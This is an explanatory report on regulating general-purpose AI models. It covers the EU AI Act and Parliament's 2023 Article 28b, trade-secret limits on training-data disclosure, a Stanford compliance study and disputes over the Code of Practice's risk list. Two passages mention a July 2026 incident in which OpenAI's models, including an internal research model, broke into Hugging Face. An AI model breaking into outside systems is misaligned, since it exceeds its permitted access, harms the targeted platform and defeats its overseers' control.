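# Regulating general-purpose AI models: independent risk review and training-data disclosure

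## What general-purpose models are and what regulators want to know about them

A general-purpose AI model is an AI model that can do many kinds of work, from translating a contract to writing software, and that companies other than its maker can build into their own products. The best-known examples are the models behind the chatbots ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini. Researchers also call them foundation models, and the European Parliament used that name in 2023 when it proposed rules for them in a draft Article 28b. The EU's Artificial Intelligence Act (AI Act) of June 2024 uses "general-purpose AI model" instead. The Act calls a company that makes one a "provider", while US state laws use "developer".

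Lawmakers in the EU and several US states want independent reviewers to check general-purpose AI models for risks to health, safety, rights and democracy. They also want the companies that develop these models to tell the public what data they trained them on. Companies have objected to parts of both demands, often arguing that the information is a trade secret. The strength of that argument depends on what a company would have to reveal and to whom.

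### How one model comes to serve many uses

Training begins with pre-training. The developer collects an enormous body of text, usually with computer code and images as well, much of it copied from the web. The model starts as billions of random numbers, called parameters or weights. A training program feeds it a passage, has it predict the next word or piece of a word (a token), and adjusts the weights slightly to make the correct token more likely. The program repeats this for trillions of tokens. Engineers call the method self-supervision because the text already contains the correct answers, so nobody has to label it. The model becomes general-purpose because getting better at predicting the next token in a chemistry textbook, a court judgment and a Polish recipe requires it to pick up some chemistry, some law and some Polish.

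The developer then fine-tunes the model on a much smaller and more carefully chosen set of data. This data includes sample conversations, people's ratings of the model's answers, problems whose solutions a program can check, and sometimes the chats of earlier users. Fine-tuning turns a model that predicts text into an assistant that follows instructions and refuses some requests.

Other companies then adapt the model by writing standing instructions for it, connecting it to their own documents, or fine-tuning it a little more. This costs much less than pre-training, so thousands of products can be built on a few models. New data can be added at each stage, so a question about a company's training data may concern web pages, paid raters' work or customers' conversations.

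Suppose three customers use the same model. One builds a tutoring app for schools, another builds software that drafts patient notes for a clinic, and the third, an election campaign, writes messages to voters. Most of the AI Act sorts AI by use. The European Commission's *AI Act* page describes four levels of risk, and its examples of high-risk uses include exam scoring and robot-assisted surgery. Under rules like these, a regulator would examine the tutoring app as an education product and the clinic's software as a medical one.

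Now suppose the model makes confident mistakes in Romanian because its pre-training data contained little Romanian. It gets a pupil's algebra, a dosage and the date of the vote wrong. Each customer can test its own product and may find the mistakes there, but only the model's developer can inspect the pre-training data or repeat the pre-training. Yet a rule based on a product's intended purpose is hard to apply to a developer whose model has no single purpose. Some harms also involve none of the three products, as when someone asks the model directly for help with a pathogen.

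The EU has also delayed its rules for particular uses of AI. The *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), a regulation amending the AI Act, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. The duties for providers of general-purpose models have applied since 2 August 2025.

### Models, systems and the companies responsible for them

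A model is a component that becomes an AI system only when someone adds further parts, such as a user interface, as the European Commission explains, citing Recital 97 of the Act. The tutoring app is a system, and the model is the weights it runs on.

The EU AI Act's *Article 3* defines a provider as whoever develops a model or system, or has one developed, and places it on the market under its own name, whether paid or free. A downstream provider is the provider of a system that integrates a model. Legally, this includes a company that builds on its own model, but people mostly use the term for a company that builds on someone else's, like the maker of the tutoring app. A school that subscribes to the app is a "deployer" under the Act, not a provider.

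Under the European Commission's guidelines, a downstream provider that fine-tunes a model becomes the model's provider only if the modification uses more than one-third of the computation that went into the original. According to the Commission's *General FAQ*, most fine-tuning falls below this threshold. A new provider above the threshold has to document only its own changes, unless the model is one with systemic risk, in which case the provider takes on all the duties for such models, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models*.

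It is harder to tell whether the EU AI Act covers models that never leave the company. Recital 97 exempts a company's own model if the company uses it only for internal processes that are not essential to providing a product or service to others and do not affect people's rights. In *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It*, Andrš (2026) warns companies against assuming that in-house models are out of scope. The warning was prompted by a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to OpenAI's own report, an internal-only research model had the broadest confirmed role in the break-in.

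### The legal definition and the 10^25 line

Article 3(63) defines a general-purpose AI model as one that "displays significant generality", can competently perform "a wide range of distinct tasks" however the provider places it on the market, and can be integrated into a variety of downstream systems or applications. The definition mentions large-scale self-supervised training as a typical case and excludes models that are still in research, development or prototyping before release.

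Providers of some of these models have heavier duties because the models pose systemic risk. Article 3(65) defines this as a risk specific to "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models. The risk must have a significant impact on the EU market, either because of the models' reach or because of actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, public security, fundamental rights or society as a whole. It must also be able to spread at scale "across the value chain", from the model into the products that others build on it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) gives as examples easier development of chemical or biological weapons, loss of control over autonomous models, and discrimination or disinformation at scale. People disagree about which of these risks a provider must assess.

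Capabilities are hard to measure, so the Act uses training compute as a proxy. Article 51 presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its training took more than 10^25 floating-point operations, which are basic arithmetic steps. A common rule of thumb is that training takes six operations per parameter per token. A model with 100 billion parameters therefore needs about 6 × 10^11 operations for each token and exceeds the threshold after roughly 17 trillion tokens.

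Meeting the threshold creates a presumption that a model poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of the model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will, and may argue that the model exceptionally poses no systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold as posing systemic risk.

The Digital Omnibus changed neither definition, and the European Commission's *Article 51*, which gives the text as of 27 July 2026, keeps the threshold at 10^25. That figure may not last, though, because what counts as "most advanced" changes as the technology improves. The Act empowers the Commission to amend the threshold by delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. According to LexisNexis' *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (2026), an internal Commission note listed a review of the compute threshold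 among that year's priorities.

### Who does the reviewing

A developer can test its own model more thoroughly than anyone else because it has the weights, the training records and the engineers, but it also wants to release the model. The AI Act relies heavily on developers reviewing their own models. Article 55, as set out in Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), requires the provider of a model with systemic risk to evaluate it using state-of-the-art methods, including adversarial testing (deliberate attempts to make the model misbehave), and to assess and mitigate the risks. The article's wording does not require an outside reviewer.

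A developer can also hire an outside firm or research group as a reviewer. The reviewer brings a fresh perspective, and its contract may give it good access. But the contract can also limit what it tests, how long it has and what it may publish, and a reviewer that hopes for more work has a reason to be lenient.

Other reviewers are independent of the developer, such as a regulator's staff, experts whom the regulator appoints, or an academic who tests the public version without asking permission. They can be blunt, but an academic with an ordinary account cannot check what the company reports about its training, and even a regulator sees only what the law lets it demand. Reviewers with more independence tend to have less access, and much of the law in this field tries to secure both.

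A reviewer's independence depends less on who pays it than on who chooses it, sets its questions and can stop publication. Under the Digital Omnibus, for example, outside bodies must assess certain high-risk systems before release. The provider pays these bodies directly, but they act on behalf of the Commission. The same regulation lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises model providers, appoint independent experts and auditors, including for systems that a company builds on its own model.

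### Who gets to know

A company may be willing to show a regulator information that it refuses to publish, so different audiences receive different information under the AI Act.

| Audience | What Articles 52 to 55 provide | Treatment of trade secrets |
|---|---|---|
| The public | A "sufficiently detailed summary" of the training content; a list of models with systemic risk | No express exception in the article on the summary; the list must respect them |
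| Regulators | Technical documentation on request, covering training, testing and evaluation results; reports of serious incidents | The provider hands them over and the authority keeps them confidential |
| Vetted experts | No documents of their own; a scientific panel can alert the Commission to a risky model | No separate rule |
| Downstream providers | Enough information to understand the model's capabilities and limits and to meet their own legal duties | The duty is subject to their protection |

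Providers that release a model's weights under a free and open-source licence do not have to provide documentation to regulators and downstream providers, unless the model carries systemic risk. They must still publish a summary of the model's training data.

Companies prefer to disclose training data to regulators rather than to everyone, and there is a case for it. Hattingh (2026), in *xAI's Trade Secrets Challenge and the Future of AI Transparency*, grants that a more controlled setting could plausibly meet some of the public interest in the data. But he points out that some risks come to light only after publication, as when someone finds years later that a listed ingredient is toxic. A regulator with a small staff will not ask every question that journalists, patients and rival scientists would. Giving vetted experts access is a compromise between regulator-only and public disclosure,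 but the articles in the table develop this option least.

### What counts as a trade secret

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2016/943* (2016) sets three conditions for information to count as a trade secret. The information must be secret, meaning that people who normally deal with such information do not generally know it and cannot readily get it. It must have commercial value because it is secret. And the person lawfully in control of it must have taken reasonable steps to keep it secret.

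US federal law defines trade secrets in much the same way. The U.S. Code (2021) covers all forms of business, scientific and technical information, expressly including compilations, methods and processes. The owner must have taken reasonable measures to keep the information secret, and it must have "independent economic value, actual or potential" from not being generally known or readily ascertainable. The Ninth Circuit's *Trade Secret—Defined*, a model jury instruction from the federal appeals court whose territory includes California, divides this definition into actual secrecy, reasonable measures and value from secrecy. Hrdy (2023), in *Independent Economic Value*, treats the European phrase "commercial value" as a very similar concept, which many countries adopted under American influence.

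A company may still have to disclose information that meets the definition of a trade secret. The directive protects holders against unlawful acquisition, use and disclosure, but it leaves in place laws that require disclosure in the public interest. A lawsuit by xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, against California's training-data law raises the question of how far the US Constitution protects trade secrets from such laws.

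Four kinds of information about training data show how much the definition leaves open. All four assume that the company has guarded the information.

A developer's data-filtering recipe, the rules it uses to remove spam, duplicates and poor writing, has the best claim to secrecy. Finding good rules takes many expensive trial runs, outsiders cannot work them out from the finished model, and a rival could use them immediately if they leaked. Hattingh uses nearly the same example and adds that a company could disclose that it filters its data without revealing how.

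The mixing proportions of a corpus, meaning the shares of web text, code, books and so on, have nearly as strong a claim to being trade secrets, since exact percentages are much like a recipe. Hattingh allows that a specific method for dividing datasets between pre-training and later training might also qualify. A statement that web text makes up more than half of the corpus probably would not, because a competitor would learn almost nothing from it.

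It is harder to say whether a list of scraped websites is a trade secret. Every address on it is public, and a site's owner can often spot the developer's crawler in the server logs. But the directive also protects information that is secret "as a body", and the US statute names compilations, so a list of a million addresses could qualify even though no single address would. It is more doubtful whether keeping the list secret has the kind of value the law requires. Secrecy might deny a rival a way to save some searching, but part of its value to the developer may be that copyright owners do not find their sites on the list. It is debatable whether that counts under a law meant to protect a commercial lead. The list is also what outsiders would most like to have, because knowing the sources helps them look for bias, deliberately planted data and test questions that leaked into training.

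The fact that a company trained on user chats has the weakest claim to trade secrecy. If the privacy policy mentions it, it is not secret. If the policy doesn't, a competitor would still gain little from knowing, and avoiding customers' annoyance is not the kind of value the definition covers. More generally, Hattingh says that claims for abstract information are harder to establish than claims for concrete detail.

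### Timeline

DLA Piper's *Artificial Intelligence in the European Union* gives the dates of the Commission's guidelines and of the Code of Practice, a voluntary EU document on how providers can meet their duties. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) reports the start of enforcement, and *New York RAISE Act* (*The Paypers*, November 2026) gives the dates of the three state safety laws.

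| Date | Law or document |
|---|---|
| 8 June 2016 | EU Trade Secrets Directive |
| June 2023 | European Parliament's position on the AI Act, with draft Article 28b |
| 13 June 2024 | AI Act: adoption |
| 1 August 2024 | AI Act: entry into force |
| 10 July 2025 | Code of Practice |
| 18 July 2025 | Commission guidelines for model providers |
| 2 August 2025 | AI Act: start of duties for model providers |
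| 1 January 2026 | California AB 2013, on training data: entry into force |
| January 2026 | California SB 53, on safety frameworks: entry into force |
| 27 July 2026 | Digital Omnibus on AI: entry into force |
| 2 August 2026 | AI Act: start of the Commission's enforcement powers over model providers |
| 1 January 2027 | New York RAISE Act: entry into force |
| Start of 2027 | Illinois SB 315: entry into force |
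| 2 August 2027 | AI Act: start of duties for models released before 2 August 2025 |

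## The European Parliament's 2023 proposal for foundation models

On 14 June 2023 the European Parliament adopted its position on the AI Act for negotiations with the EU's national governments. It included a new Article 28b, which set duties for every provider of a foundation model. The article never became law, but it included both outside review of risks and public information about training data, and several duties in the 2024 Act originated in it.

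### Why the Commission's draft left these models out

The European Commission published its draft of the AI Act in April 2021, a year and a half before ChatGPT launched. Smuha (2025), in *Regulation 2024/1689 of the Eur. Parl. & Council of June 13, 2024*, describes the Act as essentially product-safety law. Under the draft, a company's duties depended on what its system was for, so a model with no single purpose did not fit any category.

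The European Commission's draft mentioned "pre-trained models" in Recital 60, one of the explanatory paragraphs that precede the articles. The recital listed them with software tools, data and network services as things that suppliers sell to AI companies. It stated only that these suppliers should cooperate "as appropriate" with their customers and the authorities.

Smuha attributes the change of course to the rapid spread of generative AI, especially after ChatGPT came out in November 2022. Two parliamentary committees, on the internal market and on civil liberties, wrote the new article, and the European Parliament (2023) published their report on 22 May. The full Parliament then approved its amendments by 499 votes to 28, with 93 abstentions, according to the official summary of the vote, *Artificial Intelligence Act*.

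Parliament justified its proposal in new recitals, noting that companies that build on a foundation model have no control over its development and little bargaining power. It also found "significant uncertainty" about how these models, and their makers' attempts to govern themselves, would evolve. Parliament did not want to treat all foundation models as high-risk, so it wrote a separate, shorter list of duties for them. Its definition of a foundation model, quoted by the legal blog Inside Privacy, resembles the one in the final Act but requires training "on broad data at scale".

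### What Article 28b required

The first paragraph applied the article to every foundation model before release, whether the provider sold it alone, built it into a product, offered it as an online service or gave it away under an open-source licence. The article set no threshold for size or computing power.

The second paragraph listed seven duties, and point (a) dealt with risk. A provider had to show, through design, testing and analysis, that it had identified and reduced reasonably foreseeable risks to health, safety, fundamental rights, the environment, democracy and the rule of law, both before and throughout development. For example, if an election campaign used a general model to write to voters, the model's provider would have had to consider how the model might mislead them, even if it had never made a campaign tool.

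Point (a) also required the provider to document the risks that it could not remove, but did not specify who would read the document. Point (g) partly filled this gap by requiring providers to register each model in an EU database. The *Compromise proposal on General purpose AI systems/value chain*, a working draft of April 2023, required each registration to include the data sources, the computing power used, the results of internal and external tests, and the remaining risks, with the reason why the provider could not mitigate them.

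The other duties were as follows:

- Point (b) allowed only datasets that the provider had put through "appropriate data governance measures", including checks for unsuitable sources and bias.
- Point (c) required appropriate levels of performance, predictability, safety and cybersecurity. It added interpretability (how well people can understand why a model produces an output) and corrigibility (how readily they can correct it).
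- Point (d) concerned energy and waste, and would have applied only once technical standards existed.
- Point (e) required documentation and instructions for downstream providers. National authorities could consult the documentation for ten years after release.
- Point (f) required a quality management system, with some freedom to experiment.

The April draft had required providers to check the identity of their business customers, sample how those customers used the model and report serious incidents to national authorities. The Article 28b that Parliament adopted included none of these requirements, though incident reporting came back in the final Act.

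### Independent experts: an example, not a duty

The adopted point (a) required providers to reduce risks "with appropriate methods such as with the involvement of independent experts". Involving independent experts was only an example of an appropriate method, so a provider that relied entirely on its own staff could have complied.

In the April draft, the same passage read "with the involvement of independent experts", without "such as", so a provider that used only its own staff would have broken the rule. The committees' report of 22 May already had the softer wording.

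The change went further in point (c). The April draft required providers to assess their models through evaluation with independent experts, documented analysis and extensive testing. The adopted text put "appropriate methods such as" before the list, so all three methods, including extensive testing, became examples. Point (a) still required testing of some kind.

In Recital 60h, Parliament attributed its caution to a lack of expertise in assessing foundation models and noted that "third-party auditing methods are still under development". It therefore expected providers to rely mainly on internal assessments, and the recital also mentions independent evaluators only as an example. The concern was fair in 2023. If audits had been mandatory, few people could have done them well, and a poor audit can reassure the public without finding anything. But auditors gain experience by auditing, and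 Parliament accepted a version of this argument for high-risk systems, where it called more capacity for third-party assessment "essential" but still kept such assessment narrow at first.

The example might have gained force over time, because under Article 28b providers would have had to take account of the state of the art, including technical standards. If a later standard had called for outside evaluators, a provider without any would have struggled to defend its methods as appropriate. But the people writing the standards, not Parliament, would have decided whether to include that requirement.

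Article 28b did not define what made an expert "independent". The same set of amendments did include an independence rule for notified bodies, the organisations that certify certain high-risk systems. Their assessors could not have sold the provider any other service related to the matter under assessment in the previous 12 months, and had to promise not to do so for the next 12. Under Article 28b, which had no comparable rule, a provider could have chosen and paid its experts, set their questions and kept their report private.

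### A "sufficiently detailed" summary

The fourth paragraph applied only to generative AI, meaning systems that produce text, images, audio or video. It covered providers of the underlying models and companies that specialised a model to generate such content. They had to tell people that they were dealing with AI, build in safeguards against unlawful content, and document and publish a "sufficiently detailed summary of the use of training data protected under copyright law".

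The April draft had required providers to "document and disclose" their use of copyrighted training data. It did not specify whether they had to disclose this use to the public or only to an authority, or whether they could simply state that they had used copyrighted works. The adopted text required them to publish a summary, but not a full list of works.

Parliament did not decide how much detail a summary needed, or for what purpose. Suppose a novelist wants to know whether a developer trained a model on her books. She could not tell from a summary that mentions only "web text, news and books". A summary that names the main collections might reveal a pirate library that she knows contains her work, and one that lists authors would answer her question. Any of the three might count as sufficiently detailed, depending on whether the aim is to inform the public or to help copyright owners enforce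 their rights. The article stated no aim, provided no template and did not assign anyone to write one.

The disclosure requirement covered only copyrighted data, so the provider first had to work out which data copyright protected. This was difficult because copyright in Europe arises without registration, and a large collection of web pages mixes protected text from a great many owners with text that is free to use. A provider could also have left out machine-generated text or short customer chats by arguing that they were not protected, although people concerned about privacy or bias would want to know about them.

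Article 28b did not expressly protect trade secrets. Article 28 allowed trade secrets to be disclosed only with measures to keep them confidential, but that article dealt with information that companies pass to one another, and the clause applied "for the purposes of this Article". A provider resisting publication under Article 28b would have had to argue that a vaguer summary was detailed enough.

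### How providers measured up in June 2023

The day after the vote, researchers at Stanford University published *Do Foundation Model Providers Comply with the Draft EU AI Act?* (Bommasani, Klyman and colleagues, 2023), which compared the draft with what companies were then disclosing. They found 22 requirements for foundation-model providers in Parliament's text and selected the 12 that they could assess from public information. Three of the 12 concerned data, two computing resources, four the model itself and three its deployment.

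The researchers graded ten providers' flagship models from 0 to 4 on each of 12 requirements, for a maximum total of 48. The two lead authors scored every model separately, and their scores agreed substantially (Cohen's kappa was 0.74, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is the agreement expected by chance). The whole team then resolved the differences through discussion.

AI21 Labs, Aleph Alpha and Anthropic each scored below 25%, or fewer than 12 points. Only Hugging Face, with the open model BLOOM from its BigScience project, reached 75%. Tech Brew (2023) lists totals of 36 for BLOOM, 27 for Google's PaLM 2, 25 for OpenAI's GPT-4 and 21 for Meta's LLaMA.

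Many providers scored poorly, usually 0 or 1, on copyrighted data, energy use, risk mitigation, and evaluation and testing. Few gave any information about the copyright status of their training data. Many listed risks, but relatively few described what they had done about them or whether it had worked. No provider explained which risks remained and why it could not remove them, as the draft's registration rules required. Klyman told Axios (*Today's AI models flunk EU's draft rules, study finds*, 2023) that the most concerning finding was how often companies failed to disclose whether their safeguards were effective.

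Open and closed models fell short on different requirements. EleutherAI, which released its model openly, scored 19 out of 20 on data and computing resources, while PaLM 2, which Google kept under its own control, scored 11 out of 12 on deployment. Bommasani and colleagues added up the better of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's scores on each requirement, got 42 out of 48, and concluded that compliance was within reach. This total is good evidence that no single requirement was impossible, but weaker evidence that one company could meet them all because, as they acknowledge, a developer that lets anyone download its model has difficulty tracking where people use it.

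The scores measured disclosure more than safety. A company that tested its model thoroughly but published nothing would have scored badly. The study also gave every requirement equal weight, so energy reporting counted for as much as risk mitigation. It left out several of the most substantive requirements because outsiders could not check them, so the researchers thought the scores understated the difficulty of full compliance. The scores reflect the companies' practices in June 2023 and are weak evidence of their practices today.

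### Self-regulation or binding duties

Parliament, the governments and the Commission negotiated the final text in the second half of 2023, and foundation models became one of the hardest subjects to settle. In November, France, Germany and Italy set out a joint position in a "non-paper", an informal document for negotiators. *An innovation-friendly approach based on European values for the AI Act* (2023) argues that the Act should regulate uses of AI, because the risks lie in the application "rather than in the technology itself". The three governments opposed applying "un-tested norms" to foundation models and feared that unnecessary burdens would make it harder for European companies to compete globally.

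France, Germany and Italy proposed "mandatory self-regulation" through codes of conduct. Every developer would have had to publish a model card, a short document describing how the model works, what it can do and its limits. The card could have included, for example, the number of parameters, the intended use, and the results of bias studies and of security tests by red teams, people who attack a model to find its weaknesses. A governance body could have written guidelines and checked the cards, and the authority would have made suspected violations public. There would have been no penalties at first. If developers repeatedly broke the transparency rules without correcting the failures, the EU could have added sanctions after an observation period and an impact assessment.

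The card would have been compulsory for every foundation model. The examples of what it should contain included the number of parameters, which OpenAI had refused to publish for GPT-4, citing competition and safety. But they did not include training data, and a developer could have filled in the whole card from its own tests.

Fifteen industry associations, led by the technology trade association CCIA Europe, made a similar argument, asking the negotiators to regulate only high-risk applications of these models and not the technology itself. Critics saw the influence of two European developers, Mistral and Aleph Alpha, in the three governments' position. On 28 November, a group of AI experts wrote to the German government to warn against dropping foundation models from the Act.

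Parliament had already answered the claim that risks lie in the application, noting in its June recitals that downstream providers lack control over the model. If the law regulates only the product, a downstream provider is responsible for faults that only the model's provider can repair. The Stanford study gave Parliament's position some support, since providers were free to disclose more in 2023 and several of the largest had begun to disclose less. But the governments' concern about untested rules was reasonable. Parliament itself had conceded that auditing methods were immature, and nobody had yet shown how to measure a model's "corrigibility" for legal purposes.

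Negotiators also considered stricter rules for only the most powerful models. Akin Gump's *Further Progress on Clarifying Obligations on AI Foundation Models* describes a compromise text that would have let the Commission demand access to a model during an investigation. "High-impact" models would have undergone adversarial evaluation by internal or qualified external red teams. France, Germany and Italy rejected any such two-tier division of foundation models.

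The agreement of December 2023 imposed binding duties, as Parliament wanted, rather than relying on the codes the governments preferred. A few duties apply to all providers, and more apply to those whose models pose systemic risk. Codes still have a smaller role, because a provider can follow an approved code of practice to show that it complies, or else satisfy the Commission by other adequate means.

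The two-tier system kept the risk assessment requirement for models above the systemic-risk threshold but dropped it for most models. Suppose a small company releases a model well below that threshold, and clinics use it to draft patient notes. Article 28b would have required the company to identify and reduce foreseeable risks to health. Under the European Commission's *Article 53*, the company must provide documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, but it does not have to assess risks.

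The requirements for outside review of risks weakened even more. The April 2023 text required independent experts, the June text mentioned them only as an example, and the compromise text then allowed internal red teams instead. The final wording, in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 55*, requires adversarial testing but does not specify who should carry it out. The Code of Practice later reintroduced outside evaluators, with exceptions, for providers that choose to follow it.

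The public summary requirement, by contrast, became broader. It now covers all training content, so providers no longer have to separate protected from unprotected works, and it applies to every general-purpose model rather than only to generative AI. The Act kept the phrase "sufficiently detailed" but tasks the AI Office with providing a template.

### Where each part of Article 28b went

| Article 28b (June 2023) | AI Act as adopted (2024) | Whom the adopted rule covers |
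|---|---|---|
| Identify and mitigate foreseeable risks | Assess and mitigate "systemic risks at Union level", Article 55 | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Independent experts as an example of a suitable method | Absent from Articles 53 and 55; a scientific panel of independent experts assists the AI Office, and the Commission can appoint experts to evaluate models | The regulator, not the provider |
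| Document the risks that remain | No separate duty in Articles 53 or 55 | Nobody |
| Check datasets for suitability and bias | No separate duty to check; technical documentation must cover the training process | All providers, except those of open-source models without systemic risk |
| Performance, predictability, interpretability, corrigibility and safety | Model evaluation, including adversarial testing, Article 55; no express mention of interpretability or corrigibility | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
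| Cybersecurity | Adequate protection for the model and its physical infrastructure, Article 55 | Only providers of models with systemic risk |
| Reduce energy use and waste | No duty to reduce them; energy use belongs in the technical documentation | All providers, with the same open-source exception |
| Documentation for downstream providers | Kept in Article 53, subject to the protection of trade secrets | All providers, with the same open-source exception |
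| Quality management system | No such duty in Articles 53 or 55 | Nobody |
| Registration of every model in an EU database | Notification to the Commission, which publishes a list | Only models with systemic risk |
| Safeguards against unlawful content, for generative AI | A policy to comply with copyright law, Article 53; no wider duty there | All providers |
| Public summary of copyrighted training data, for generative AI | Public summary of all training content, following a template, Article 53 | All providers, including those of open-source models |
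| No duty to report serious incidents (dropped after the April draft) | Reports to the AI Office, Article 55 | Only providers of models with systemic risk |

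## Which risks must be assessed: the dispute over the EU Code of Practice

The AI Act contains no definitive list of the risks that providers of models with systemic risk must assess, but the Code of Practice supplied one in July 2025. Providers that sign its safety chapter must always assess four risks: weapons of mass destruction, loss of control over a model, large cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. They assess other risks, including discrimination and invasions of privacy, only if those risks pass a test that the provider applies itself. Several politicians who negotiated the Act objected that this contradicts what they had agreed.

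### What the Act requires

Article 55 requires providers to assess and mitigate "possible systemic risks at Union level" that may stem from a model's development, release or use. Because the article mentions use, a provider's responsibility extends beyond its own laboratory.

Recital 110 of the EU AI Act lists examples of systemic risks, including major accidents, disruption of critical sectors and serious consequences for public health, but also negative effects on democratic processes and the spread of "illegal, false, or discriminatory content". According to the recital, systemic risks increase with a model's capabilities and reach.

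A recital helps people interpret a law but creates no duties. The Act's definition of systemic risk also requires the risk to be "specific to the high-impact capabilities" of general-purpose models, a condition that the recital's examples do not include. If an employer uses a very capable model to sort job applications and it marks down applicants with foreign names, that is a risk to fundamental rights, but a much weaker model could do the same. On a strict reading, the risk is not specific to high-impact capabilities, because those capabilities do not cause the harm. On a looser reading it is, because the stronger model does more damage when more employers use and trust it. The Act does not settle which reading is right.

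### How the list changed between drafts

The Commission appointed independent experts to lead the drafting, and around 1,000 stakeholders took part. The first draft, from November 2024, listed six systemic risks. One was large-scale illegal discrimination. Another was persuasion and manipulation, with election interference and loss of trust in the media as examples.

In December, the *Second Draft General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (Oliver, Peukert, Samwald et al., 2024) reduced the list to five by merging automated AI research into "loss of human oversight". It kept illegal discrimination on the list and included the criteria for choosing risks. Some criteria came from the Act's definition, and others were practical, such as whether a provider could meaningfully assess the risk by examining its model. The draft attributed the discrimination risk to "model propensities", meaning a model's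 tendencies rather than its capabilities. This may have made the entry hard to defend once the drafters applied the capability condition strictly.

In a note in the same draft, the AI Office pointed out that "systemic risk" has to mean the same thing for every provider, including those that do not sign the Code. The list of risks might therefore belong in the Office's own guidelines.

The third draft, published on 11 March 2025 (European Commission, *Third Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice published*, 2025), moved discrimination off the compulsory list. *Third Draft of the GPAI Code of Practice Misses the Mark* (2025), an analysis by the digital-rights group Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), explains that providers had to consider a risk on the optional list if it was reasonably foreseeable, but had to assess it further only if it was specific to high-impact capabilities.

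| Draft | Risks that providers always assess | Other risks |
|---|---|---|
| First, November 2024 | Cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) weapons; loss of control; automated AI research; persuasion and manipulation; illegal discrimination | Providers "may" identify more, such as privacy infringements |
| Second, December 2024 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; illegal discrimination; loss of human oversight | Providers consider a further list, including privacy and intimate images made without consent |
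| Third, March 2025 | Cyber offence; CBRN weapons; harmful manipulation; loss of control | Discrimination joins the optional list |
| Final, July 2025 | The same four | Providers search five types of risk, including risks to fundamental rights, and assess those that meet the Act's definition |

### The negotiators' letter

Later in March, eight of the Act's negotiators wrote to Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for the Code. Seven were current or former members of the European Parliament, from four political groups. The eighth, Carme Artigas, had represented the national governments during Spain's presidency of the Council. They argued as follows:

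1. The Act exists to protect health, safety and fundamental rights, including democracy and the rule of law.
2. Its definition of systemic risk names fundamental rights and society as a whole, and Recital 110 mentions discrimination, disinformation and democratic processes.
3. A model enters the systemic-risk class because of its capabilities, or because the Commission designates it for its size, impact and reach.
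4. Once a model is in that class, its provider must assess any systemic risk it poses. The risks need no further filter, just as very large platforms must assess their risks under the Digital Services Act, the EU's law on online services.
5. The draft Code confused the criteria for designating a model with the risks that the model then presents to society.
6. Only the legislature may decide the essential rules of a law, so a code of practice cannot narrow them.

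The negotiators were right about the Act's purpose, and nobody disputes that the definition mentions fundamental rights. Their charge of confusion is weaker, because they quoted the part of the definition that names those rights but left out the earlier words, which require the risk itself to be specific to high-impact capabilities. This condition is in the definition of the risk as well as the rules on designating models, so the drafters did not have to borrow it from those rules.

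However, suppose the Commission designated a fairly ordinary model for its reach because it came installed on 100 million phones. Under the strict reading, the provider would take on the heavier duties but have almost nothing to assess, since few of the model's risks would be specific to the most advanced capabilities. Lawmakers are unlikely to have intended this, which is a good reason to read "specific to" more loosely.

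The letter also described the assessment of risks to rights and democracy as "entirely voluntary", which was an exaggeration. Providers still had to assess manipulation, the most direct risk to elections, and they had to consider the risks on the optional list. But they decided whether any risk on that list needed further work.

The argument about the legislature's powers depends on the Code's effect. The EU court ruling that the negotiators cited concerned a binding decision of the Council, whereas signing the Code is voluntary and, under its own terms, following it is not conclusive evidence of compliance. The Code therefore does not change the legal meaning of Article 55. In practice, however, the Commission and the AI Board, which represents the member states, have confirmed the Code as an adequate way to show compliance, so a signatory that follows it has little reason to look for risks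 that the Code leaves out.

### The case for a short list

The experts who led the drafting defended their choice mainly by citing the definition of systemic risk. In a statement reproduced in the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* (2025), they called the link to the most advanced capabilities the "core component" of systemic risk. They had assumed that only 5 to 15 providers would have these duties, and they asked the Commission to enforce the duties only for risks specific to frontier capabilities. A short list also has a practical advantage, because a provider that has to assess every conceivable harm may assess them all poorly.

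Risks to rights also tend to arise in use. Whether the employer's software rejects applicants unfairly depends on its instructions, the cut-off score and whether a person checks the results, and the model's provider may know none of this. But the provider can give its model thousands of pairs of applications that differ only in the applicant's name. If the model scores one group lower, every recruitment product built on it may inherit the problem. The risks of biological attacks and cyberattacks also arise in use, and the Code requires providers to assess both.

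Measurement is a more serious problem. In *EU AI Act* (2025), a response to the third draft, Hugging Face objected that developers would define both "harmful" and "manipulation" for themselves, although their commercial interests might conflict with public health. It saw no convincing evidence that more capable models played a major role in misinformation on online platforms. But it made similar objections about biological weapons and loss of control, and considered only cyber offence concrete enough to measure. If a risk had to be easy to measure to be included, three of the four compulsory risks would have been in doubt. Hugging Face's description of loss of control as close to science fiction also looks less credible now, because OpenAI's models broke into its own platform 16 months later.

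*Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) distinguishes problems on which scientists lack consensus from those where companies fail to apply methods that experts already agree on. Measuring a model's effect on an election is a problem of the first kind. Testing for discrimination by comparing paired job applications is much easier, yet the drafters removed discrimination from the list of risks that must be assessed.

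The drafters also argued that other laws were better suited to the risks on the optional list. They pointed to the AI Act's own rules for AI systems, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the Digital Services Act and the Digital Markets Act, which regulates dominant platforms. CDT went through these laws and found gaps in each:

- The AI Act's rules for systems apply mainly to high-risk uses. The maker of a high-risk product must manage only those risks that it can reduce through its own design or through technical information, which may exclude a fault in the underlying model.
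- The GDPR's application to AI models was still under discussion, and regulators planned to judge case by case whether a model contained personal data.
- The Digital Services Act requires risk assessments only from platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU.
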